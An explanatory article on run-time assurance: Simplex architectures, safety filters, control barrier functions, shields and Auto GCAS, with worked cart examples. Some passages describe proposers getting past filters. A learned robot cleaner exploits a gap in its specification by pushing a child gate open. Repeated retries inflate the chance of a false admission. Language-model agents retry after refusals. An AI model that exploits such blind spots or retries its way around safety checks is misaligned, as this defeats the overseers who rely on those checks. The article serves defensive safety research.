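# Does splitting a learned goal proposer from a verified executor keep capable agents safe?

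## What does it mean to separate a learned proposer from a verified executor?

Some AI systems have two parts, a proposer and an executor. The proposer learns from data or experience and suggests what to do next. It may be a neural network that steers a robot or a language model that writes a plan. The executor, which does not learn, carries out the proposals. It usually contains a filter that checks each proposal before it is carried out, and a fallback that takes over when the filter rejects one. The fallback is a simple controller or default action that the designers have already shown to be safe.

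The arrangement predates its use with machine learning. Control engineers call it run time assurance, safety filtering or sandboxing, and the Simplex architecture is a classic form of it. The proposer can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The pilot was the proposer, and the system could recover the aircraft without a model of why his commands had gone wrong.

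### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many learned proposers come out of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate safety filters, and the same example can illustrate reinforcement learning. At each moment the cleaner is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge, and where the furniture and people are. It takes an action, such as turning left or driving forward, which leads to a new state. The new state depends partly on chance, since wheels slip and people walk about. The cleaner also receives a reward, a number that scores the step, such as the grams of dust it just picked up.

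This set-up can be written mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. A policy is the rule that picks an action in every state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The cleaner's designers choose the reward but don't specify how to clean, and training finds behaviour that scores well.

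Such a learner has to fall down the stairs to learn that falling is bad. To provide safety during training as well as afterwards, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a shield, a filter that an algorithm computes in advance from a specification and a coarse model of the environment. The specification is a formal statement of what must never happen. In the paper's examples, a water tank must never hold less than one litre, and a valve must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. For the cleaner, the specification might forbid going over the edge of the stairs or hitting a person.

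The filter must keep the system inside the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent every violation. A filter that checked only for immediate violations would act too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. If the car can brake at one unit of deceleration and the wall is at distance d, it can stop in time only when its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2d. The states that meet this condition form the car's recoverable set.

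### How a filter acts on a proposal

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes filters with a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if the filter has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may return 0 for a safe action, but never 1 for an unsafe one. A filter with this property is sound, given its model of the world. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a filter that rejects everything is sound, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving. A filter that rejects few safe proposals is called permissive.

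Now suppose the cleaner is near the stairs and proposes to drive forward at 50 centimetres per second, but the filter can verify only speeds up to 20.

If the filter vetoes the proposal, the fallback runs instead and the cleaner stops. Krasowski and colleagues call this action replacement, and note that the substitute can also be picked at random from the verified actions. With a ready-made fallback, the filter only has to check one action and have one safe response available. In complex situations where time is short, more than that may not be feasible.

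The filter can also replace the proposal with the nearest allowed action, so that the cleaner goes forward at 20. This method, called action projection, chooses the action â closest to the proposed action a, subject to φ(s, â) = 1. It preserves more of the original proposal than a veto does, but it needs a sensible measure of distance between actions. Sometimes there isn't one, because actions such as "dock" and "turn left" lack the natural order that speeds have.

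The filter can also act beforehand by giving the proposer a list of allowed actions to choose from, here the speeds from 0 to 20. This is called action masking. If the policy assigns a probability to each of a finite number of actions, masking sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one. The filter has to do more work, and do it earlier, because it must verify a good range of actions before the proposer picks one. If it can verify only one or two, the proposer has almost nothing to explore as it learns. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can either provide a list beforehand or correct the action afterwards.

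Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All of them kept the system safe, and plain replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. The choice of method still affects learning because it changes the filtered environment, which is the environment the learner interacts with when every action passes through the filter first.

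### Single actions, subgoals and whole plans

So far every proposal has been a single action, and the filter has to check each one as fast as the machine acts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what such a filter needs besides correct mathematics: it must return an answer before each control deadline, have fresh estimates of the state, and have a fallback for when the calculation fails.

The split can also be made at a higher level, where the proposer may name a subgoal, such as "clean the landing", and leave the movements to a lower-level controller. Options, which are reusable skills with their own conditions for starting and stopping, are one formal version of this. The reference governor in control engineering is similar in that it changes the target a controller receives instead of the command it sends out. Subgoals are fewer than actions and easier for a person to read, but an agent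 can still behave unsafely on its way to a safe subgoal. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that accelerates too hard on the way. A filter on subgoals therefore needs either a trustworthy controller below it or another filter.

At the highest level, the proposer hands over a whole plan. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a language model drafts a sequence of robot actions, and an external formal verifier checks it against a description of the task, flagging it as unsafe if any action has unmet preconditions or breaks a safety constraint. Checking the whole sequence can expose steps that are harmful only in combination, but it also leaves time for the world to change between the check and execution. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a plan can pass verification while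 relying on stale perception or on predicates that leave out something relevant.

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one intermediate arrangement, in which an untrusted source drafts several actions at once. A trusted verifier simulates the draft and stops at the first unsafe step. The system then executes the longest safe opening sequence whose cost is also acceptable. If there is none, it calls a slower, trusted solver for the next action.

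### What "verified" means

In this field, "verified" means that someone has proved mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a specification. This is a stronger claim than the everyday sense of "tested", because a proof covers every case the specification allows and tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. It is also narrower, because the proof applies only to the model and the specification.

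The model describes how the world can behave. For the cleaner, it would include top speed, stopping distance and the position of the stairs. The proof shows that if the cleaner starts in the recoverable set and the world behaves as the model allows, no series of proposals will take it over the edge. If a newly polished floor doubles the stopping distance, the second condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. A model can be useful without being exact. Krasowski and colleagues ask that it be conformant, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, even if it also includes behaviour that never occurs. They think safety cannot be proved without such a model.

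A proof is also limited by its specification. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, caution that a proof establishes what people stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system meets its users' needs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI coding agents wrote together with its proofs, lists a correct proof of a wrong specification as a remaining risk, and adds that a compiler bug could undo a guarantee that holds for the source code. Some rules are hard to state formally. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the gap between vague safety rules in natural language and logic that a machine can check.

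Even a recent, highly automated proof project has a limited scope. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which proves properties of software libraries using specifications from existing test programs. Each proof covers exactly the calls that the test program makes, up to a size limit of 64 megabytes, and relies on a model of the processor and the operating system.

*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), which covers software for medical devices, groups the gaps that remain after a proof into properties nobody thought to state, assumptions about hardware and environment, and the argument that the model matches the real software. Even with these gaps, a proof is much better than no proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a list of small, specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

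Filters that are neural networks do not get this benefit automatically. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) attributes the lack of a guarantee to the network's approximation error and describes further checks, some of them statistical, that can restore a weaker or more local guarantee.

### The promise and the worry

The split is attractive because learned components change quickly. A company may retrain a model every few weeks, and a full proof about a large neural network is rarely available even once. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety case should attach to the gate (their word for the filter), so that developers can retrain, update or replace the proposer without repeating the argument. Hobbs and colleagues make the same case for aircraft and other machines. They argue that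 the safety mechanism does not get harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, but add that developers still need some confidence in that controller.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend the idea to machines that incorporate large general-purpose models. They separate the model's capability from its authority. Its makers can make it as capable as they can manage, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitored safety conditions hold. In principle, this need not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy running behind an ideal filter, which blocks only what it must, performs exactly as well as the best policy that follows the safety rule without a filter. Nobody can compute the ideal filter for most real robots, so designers use filters that block more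 than necessary.

Zhou and colleagues offer evidence that this separation can keep a system within its constraints even when the proposer is very unreliable. They had a language model with 12 billion parameters manage a battery. When the system executed the model's proposals directly, it broke the constraints in 98% of episodes. When a verifier checked the proposals first, it never broke them. The proof of this guarantee assumes an exact check of feasibility and a trusted solver that can always supply a safe action.

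Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and behind a filter, only admitted proposals can earn any. Training therefore favours the admitted proposals that score best, including those admitted by mistake. A harmful proposal that the filter admits is a blind spot. If it also earns a high reward, a proposer that learns well is likely to find it when it works behind the filter for long or searches hard.

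Suppose a child gate blocks the stairs in the cleaner's house, and the landing behind it is dusty. The specification forbids falls and collisions, and counts a contact as a collision only above a certain force. A cleaner rewarded for collecting dust could learn to push the gate open gently enough to avoid a collision, clean the landing and stop before the top step. The filter would allow all of these actions because none violates the specification, but the gate would be left open and the toddler could reach the stairs after waking up. A less capable learner might never have discovered that the gate moves. This is similar to reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward while failing at the task the reward was meant to measure, except that here the cleaning goes well.

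Wan and colleagues show that a proposer can get a harmful proposal past a filter simply by retrying, without training or hostile intent. Suppose a filter tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits a harmful one 5% of the time. If the proposer submits ten different harmful proposals and the system executes the first that passes, the probability that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is 92%. This calculation assumes that the filter's errors are independent; if they all coincide, retrying does not raise the probability above 5%. The calculation applies to filters that judge by a learned score, a batch of simulations or a statistical test, but not to a filter that is sound in the strict sense, which has no such error rate.

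Zhou and colleagues tested their system against two attackers. The first had complete information about the verifier, dynamics and costs, and replanned at every step to break a constraint. It never succeeded, because the system fell back on its trusted solver each time and lost only speed. The second was a neural network trained to make permissible but high-cost proposals. It broke no constraint either, but it drove costs above those of an ordinary forecast-based proposer, and a separate cost check kept the damage within a set limit.

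## How does a Simplex-style system decide when to overrule the learned part?

The Simplex architecture divides a control system into four parts. The advanced controller is the proposer. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is the fallback. The decision module, or filter, chooses at each moment which of the two controls the machine. The fourth part is the plant, which is control engineers' name for the machine itself, such as a cart, an aircraft or a chemical reactor.

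Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in work published between 1998 and 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original aims were to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running. Both aims required protection against software that might be wrong in ways nobody could list beforehand. Although neither involved machine learning, neural networks pose the same problem. Running several copies of one program gives little protection, because the copies share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) places the architecture in a tradition of pairing components that work in different ways, so that they are less likely to fail together.

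### A switching rule for a cart

The filter has to hand over control before the machine leaves the recoverable set. Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 4 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The filter decides every 0.1 seconds, and between decisions the cart follows its last command.

A filter might check only whether the cart could hit the wall before the next decision. In 0.1 seconds the cart covers at most 4 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.405 metres, so this filter would let the proposer continue when the wall is half a metre away. But the cart needs 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop, so a crash would already be unavoidable even though the next state would be safe.

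Switching at 4 metres is also too late. If the filter admits one more command when the wall is 4.01 metres away, the cart may be 3.605 metres from the wall at the next decision and moving faster than before. The rule has to allow for one more period under the proposer, at its worst, followed by a full stop:

- The cart covers at most 0.405 metres during the period.
- It ends the period at no more than 4 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.1 m/s.
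- Stopping from 4.1 m/s takes 4.1² / (2 × 2) = 4.2025 metres.

The total is 4.6075 metres, so the fallback must take over when the wall is closer than about 4.61 metres. For a speed v, decision period T, greatest acceleration a and braking b, the filter can leave the proposer in control as long as the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b).

Suppose the cart is 4.6075 metres from the wall and the proposer commands full acceleration. At the next decision, the cart is 4.2025 metres away and moving at 4.1 m/s. The rule now requires 4.825 metres, so the fallback takes over. The cart stops just as it reaches the wall, so a real design would add a buffer. The same reasoning applies at every decision, however the proposer picks its commands.

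A filter that can read the proposed command doesn't have to assume the worst possible command. If the command is to coast for the next tenth of a second, the cart will travel 0.4 metres and still be moving at 4 m/s, so the filter can admit the command down to a distance of 4.4 metres. One of the algorithms Hobbs and colleagues present works this way. It predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to, admits the command if that state is in the recoverable set, and otherwise applies the fallback.

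The handover distance depends heavily on the decision period. If the filter decided only every half second, the same cart would have to hand over control 7.19 metres from the wall.

### Checking a region or simulating a recovery

The cart's recoverable set has a simple formula, so the filter only has to compare two numbers. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of filter explicit because its designers work out the safe region in advance. For a machine with many interacting parts, that calculation may be impossible or may give a region much smaller than the true one.

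An implicit filter simulates the fallback instead. For the cart, it would simulate one more period under the proposer and then full braking, and admit the proposal if the simulated cart stopped in time. This works better in changing surroundings, because the designers can update the simulation without recomputing a whole region. But predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, and a simulation that checks positions only at intervals can miss a collision between checks.

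The simulation also needs an endpoint, which can be any state in which the machine can remain safe indefinitely. A car can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft might settle into a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of such states a backup set. Even a small backup set can be useful, because the filter can admit any proposal that leaves a safe path back to it.

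### Black-Box Simplex

In the original architecture, engineers must prove that the fallback, called the baseline controller, works before they use it. This can be as hard as the problem they were trying to avoid. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement, so the baseline controller can be a neural network and can make mistakes.

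The system always keeps a plan, which is a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step, the proposer suggests one command, and the baseline controller writes a new plan that starts with this command and then leads to safety. The filter simulates the whole new plan. If the plan stays safe throughout and ends in a condition that remains safe forever, the filter replaces the old plan with it and the machine executes the proposed command. If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine executes the next command of the old plan.

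The proof is by induction. The first stored plan is safe, and the filter only ever replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. We still have to trust the filter, its model of the machine, and the first plan. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the filter never overrules a proposer whose commands all leave a safe plan available, provided that the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists and the filter accepts every safe plan. These conditions are hard to meet, and a real system will sometimes reject a good command because the baseline controller failed to find a safe plan.

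Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre. The proposer sends every aircraft straight across, which would make them collide in the middle. The baseline controller is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are a compressed, imperfect copy of the original controller, a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes. Researchers had mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run it against every other aircraft and follow the advice about the closest one. The first stored plan has all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

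With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and changed their routes much less. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

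A margin of half a foot is meaningful only if the simulation is accurate. The aircraft study used ordinary simulation, and its only allowance for wind or sensor error was the gap between 1,500 and 500 feet. In a separate study with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues accounted for uncertainty by calculating every position each robot might reach, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. But a stored list of commands does not correct for errors as they arise, so the possible positions spread out over time, and a plan that is safe in an exact simulation may fail this stricter check.

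### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter switches from one controller to another. A filter based on a control barrier function instead limits the proposer's commands, and the limit tightens as danger approaches. The designers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter admits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region h is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly. On the edge the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further and the machine can't leave.

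If a proposal breaks the inequality, the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies it, which is the action projection described earlier. For many machines the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u is the command. The inequality then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Once the state is known, this is linear in u, and a computer can find the closest command quickly.

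For the cart, a suitable function is h = 4d − v², which is zero when the cart has just enough room to stop. If u is the acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt = −4v − 2vu. With the simple choice α(h) = h, the inequality becomes

u ≤ h / (2v) − 2.

At 4 m/s, the cart may accelerate at 1 m/s² when the wall is 10 metres away. At 8 metres it may only coast, at 6 metres it has to brake at 1 m/s², and at 4 metres it has to brake as hard as it can. A steeper α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α(h) = 4h, the cart could accelerate fully until it was 5.5 metres from the wall. These figures assume the filter acts continuously. A filter that acts every tenth of a second needs an extra margin, for the same reason the Simplex filter does.

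Hobbs and colleagues compared Simplex filters with barrier filters on a similar simulated cart, using a proposer that always commanded full acceleration. The Simplex filters switched abruptly between full acceleration and full braking, while the barrier filters reduced the acceleration gradually and were slightly more conservative. They also describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that uses barrier functions daily. People anywhere can upload code to control its small wheeled robots. Checking each program beforehand would be far too much work, so a filter adjusts the robots' movements only when needed to prevent collisions.

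A barrier filter depends on the function h, the model and the optimisation. The machine must have an available command that satisfies the inequality from every state in the safe region. For the cart, full braking always does. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that constructing a suitable function for nonlinear machines with limited actuators is an open problem. They add that conflicting constraints can leave the optimisation with no solution, and that it may not finish in time when the dynamics are less convenient. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no answer.

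### How an algorithm computes a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues proposed filters for reinforcement learning called shields, which they derive by treating safety as a game. The agent chooses an action, and then the environment chooses a response that the model allows. The agent wins if it can avoid every forbidden state forever, whatever the environment chooses.

In a simplified example, a cart moves toward a wall on a track divided into cells, with a top speed of three cells per turn. On each turn, the agent can lower the cart's speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one. The cart then moves that many cells, and if it is moving, the slippery floor may carry it one cell further. The cart crashes if its distance to the wall falls to zero.

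The algorithm works backwards from the crash states. It first marks every state in which the floor can cause a crash on the next turn, whatever the agent does. For example, it marks the state in which a cart at speed 2 is two cells from the wall, because the cart may slide two cells even if it slows to speed 1. The algorithm then marks every state from which the floor can force the cart into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the recoverable set. To be in this set, the cart must be at least one cell from the wall at speeds 0 and 1, three cells at speed 2, and six cells at speed 3.

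The shield allows an action if every possible response leaves the cart in this set. At speed 2 and a distance of six cells, the cart may slow down or keep its speed, since the worst slide at speed 2 would leave it three cells from the wall. It is not allowed to speed up, and at five cells it has to slow down. The algorithm produces a braking rule like the one for the continuous cart, without anyone deriving a formula or designing a fallback.

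This kind of shield prevents every crash in its model, and it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a crash. But the algorithm has to check every combination of position, speed and any other variable that affects safety, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as variables are added.

### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that requires certainty may block nearly everything when every useful action carries a small risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a sensor fails. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the chance of an accident after each possible action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on, and blocks actions whose risk is too high. Some designs use a fixed limit, and others compare each action's risk with that of the safest one available.

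These checks don't control the total risk. Suppose the specification allows a 10% chance of an accident over a whole journey, and the agent comes to two shortcuts that each carry a 6% risk. A shield that checks only the next action allows both, because each risk is below 10%. But an agent that takes both has a 1 − 0.94² = 11.6% chance of an accident. For this reason, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the common type of probabilistic shield doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

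One remedy is for the shield to track how much risk the agent has already taken. But Heck and colleagues show that even a shield with perfect memory cannot both keep the total risk within a limit for every agent and leave every safe agent alone. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit that always leads to an accident, and the specification allows an accident with probability 0.5. A robot that takes the bad exit only in the left room meets the specification, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. The shield can observe what the robot does in the room it enters, but not what it would have done in the other, so to avoid interfering with either robot it must allow the bad exit in both rooms. It would then also allow a robot that always takes the bad exit and has an accident every time.

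Heck and colleagues construct shields that allow fewer actions in order to keep the guarantee. One version assumes the worst about the paths the agent didn't take. In their experiments, it allowed the same actions as a shield that accepts no risk. Another version starts strict and adds permissions one at a time, from recorded behaviour or during operation, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It allowed considerably more actions, but may need a very large record of past situations.

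### Runtime assurance in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, is an implicit Simplex system. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map to continually predict the path its recovery manoeuvre would follow. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre, a pull-up that reaches about five times the force of gravity. On the F-16, it always uses this manoeuvre instead of calculating the best escape each time, so the manoeuvre is easier to verify and familiar to pilots.

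Its developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. During a study of its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

The developers therefore had to find out how long the system could wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. If the system acts within those 1.5 seconds, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. The system carried out more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight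 hours during one flight-test programme, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The final flight included low passes over the desert to check for unwanted activations.

The same priorities make Auto GCAS less strict than a sound filter. When a supporting system such as navigation fails, Auto GCAS does not intervene, because a recovery based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can override it or turn it off. Leaving the proposer unchecked in those situations is reasonable when it is a trained pilot, who is usually right, but would be harder to justify if it were an untested neural network.

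The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, and Air Force Magazine reported that it saved two pilots in its first four months. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page whose fleet figures date from around 2019, says the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the company's Israeli head said it had saved at least that many when she announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to Israel's F-16s, according to the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

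It isn't always clear what counts as a save. According to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In that case, over Alaska in 2020, the software pulled a disoriented pilot out of a dive. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

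Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. This is the developer's estimate, and the tallies of saves don't test it because they leave out the crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the saves are good evidence that a simple fallback can rescue a machine from a proposer that has failed completely. They are weaker evidence about proposers that learn, since pilots don't practise against the system millions of times to find out what it will let through.

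An aircraft's safety rules can also conflict. A drone may have to avoid the ground and other aircraft while staying inside its permitted airspace, with a separate monitor and recovery manoeuvre for each rule. One modular design described by Hobbs and colleagues deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify each part separately, but the drone may leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground. A single system that considers all the dangers together can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every rule, but it costs much more and takes longer to build.

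### The cost of caution and of repeated switching

A filter that underestimates the recoverable set is safe but intervenes too early. Suppose the cart's floor is sometimes wet, which can reduce braking from 2 m/s² to 1. If the filter can't detect a wet floor, it has to use the lower figure, and the handover distance at 4 m/s rises from 4.61 metres to 8.81. On a dry floor, the proposer loses more than four metres of usable track for no benefit.

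Jäger and colleagues reduce the computation needed during operation by doing most of the analysis in advance. They divide the possible conditions into small ranges and calculate a recoverable region for each, so that the filter can use the one that fits the current situation. They also allow several fallbacks, because one may be able to recover from states where another can't. On a wheeled robot whose learned controller imitated example behaviour, the filter took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. Neural Simplex instead passes some information from the fallback to the proposer, so that the filter has to intervene less often.

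Another problem is repeated switching between the proposer and the filter, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s and is 4.60 metres from the wall, just inside the handover distance, with a proposer that always accelerates. The filter rejects the proposal and brakes for a tenth of a second. The cart is then 4.21 metres from the wall and moving at 3.8 m/s. The rule requires only 4.19 metres at that speed, so the filter accepts the next proposal. The cart accelerates for a tenth of a second, and the filter has to brake again. Chattering wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

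Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with Simplex switching and present barrier functions as a smoother alternative, whereas Jäger and colleagues count chattering as a weakness of barrier filters and prefer Simplex. The two positions are compatible. A barrier filter's output changes smoothly when the state does, but near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can switch a constraint on and off many times a second. A Simplex filter switches abruptly, but its designers can control how often.

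A Simplex-style system usually latches the fallback, keeping it in control until the machine meets a separate condition for release. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. For other machines the condition might be a minimum time, a larger safety margin or a person's approval. Latching makes the machine's behaviour steadier but delays the proposer's return to control.

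Designers can also blend the two controllers, giving the fallback more weight as the machine gets closer to danger. The commands then change smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out. If the proposer steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands sends the machine straight into it. Designers therefore have to prove that the combination is safe, even if they have already proved that each controller works on its own.

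## When does the safety guarantee hold whatever the proposer does?

The cart's filter works with any proposer because it has the exact distance and speed and applies a rule that makes no errors. Many filters must rely on noisy sensors, statistical tests or learned scores, so they sometimes admit a harmful proposal. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues worked out what such a filter must guarantee for its designers to retrain or replace the proposer without a new safety argument. They began with a common type of filter that doesn't meet this requirement.

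### Inflation by repeated tries

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can't brake on a wet floor, and all ten corridors it can choose from have just been mopped. Each corridor has its own sensor, which reads a wet floor as dry 5% of the time. The proposer suggests the corridors in turn, and the robot takes the first one the filter admits, so it stays safe only if all ten sensors are right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the filter admits at least one wet corridor is about 40%, as in the earlier calculation for repeated tries. For k tries and a false-admission rate α, the chance is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

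The probability is higher than with independent errors if no two sensors are ever wrong at the same time. This is the worst case, where the individual probabilities add up to 50% for ten corridors and 100% for twenty. For k corridors, the probability lies between α, when all the errors coincide, and the smaller of 1 and kα.

These figures assume that every proposal is harmful. When some are good, the robot may take a good one first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for this case. The probability of ending up with a good proposal approaches the share of good proposals among those the filter admits. Suppose a filter admits 95% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. If half the proposals are good, about 5% of the admitted ones are bad. If only one in a hundred is good, 84% of the admitted ones are bad. A filter that looks reliable with one proposer can therefore fail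 badly with another.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in maths problems. They asked experts to grade solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. Of these solutions, 28% were wrong on problems where a model needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. The problems that took more attempts were also harder, so the results don't isolate the effect of retrying, but they show that an accepted answer deserves less trust when it follows many rejections.

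Retries also matter when an agent acts in several steps. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in a sandboxed command line. A filter refused commands that a second model scored as too risky, and the agent could then try something else. At two different risk thresholds, the agents broke the safety policy in 28.8% and 16.5% of episodes. Counting each refusal as the end of the episode would have given 24.5% and 10.0%. Some of the increase may reflect longer episodes, which give an agent more chances to go wrong. Still, someone who counted refusals as stops would have approved the first threshold under the study's 25% limit, even though the violation rate in live runs was above it.

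Asking more judges about each proposal may not help much. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems. Limiting retries does more to contain the inflation. The filter in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, checks at most three proposals before ending the task. But a limit doesn't improve a weak check, and this filter reduced unsafe completions only from 37.8% to 33.3%.

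Designers can also divide the permitted error among the tries. With ten corridors, a false-admission rate of 0.5% for each sensor keeps the total chance of a false admission at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are related. But the stricter threshold also rejects more dry corridors. A sensor with Gaussian noise that originally rejected 5% of them would now reject about 24%. Designers also have to know the maximum number of tries in advance.

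### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the filter certify a whole set of actions at once. They call an action viable in a given state if it keeps to the specification and leaves the fallback able to recover. Before considering any proposal, the filter computes the set of actions it will admit. The designers then have to limit the probability that this set contains any unviable action. That probability doesn't depend on how many suggestions the proposer makes, because repeating a suggestion doesn't change whether it is in the set.

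To compute the set, the filter estimates a region that contains the machine's true state with high probability. It then admits only the actions that are viable in every state in that region.

For example, suppose the cart's sensors put the wall 5.2 metres away, give or take 0.5, and the speed at 4 m/s, give or take 0.1. The worst case is a distance of 4.7 metres and a speed of 4.1 m/s. With braking of 2 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the filter can admit any acceleration up to about 0.41 m/s². The proposer may suggest a thousand accelerations, but if the true distance and speed are within the stated ranges, every one that the filter admits is safe. The only possible statistical error is that the true distance or speed lies outside those ranges.

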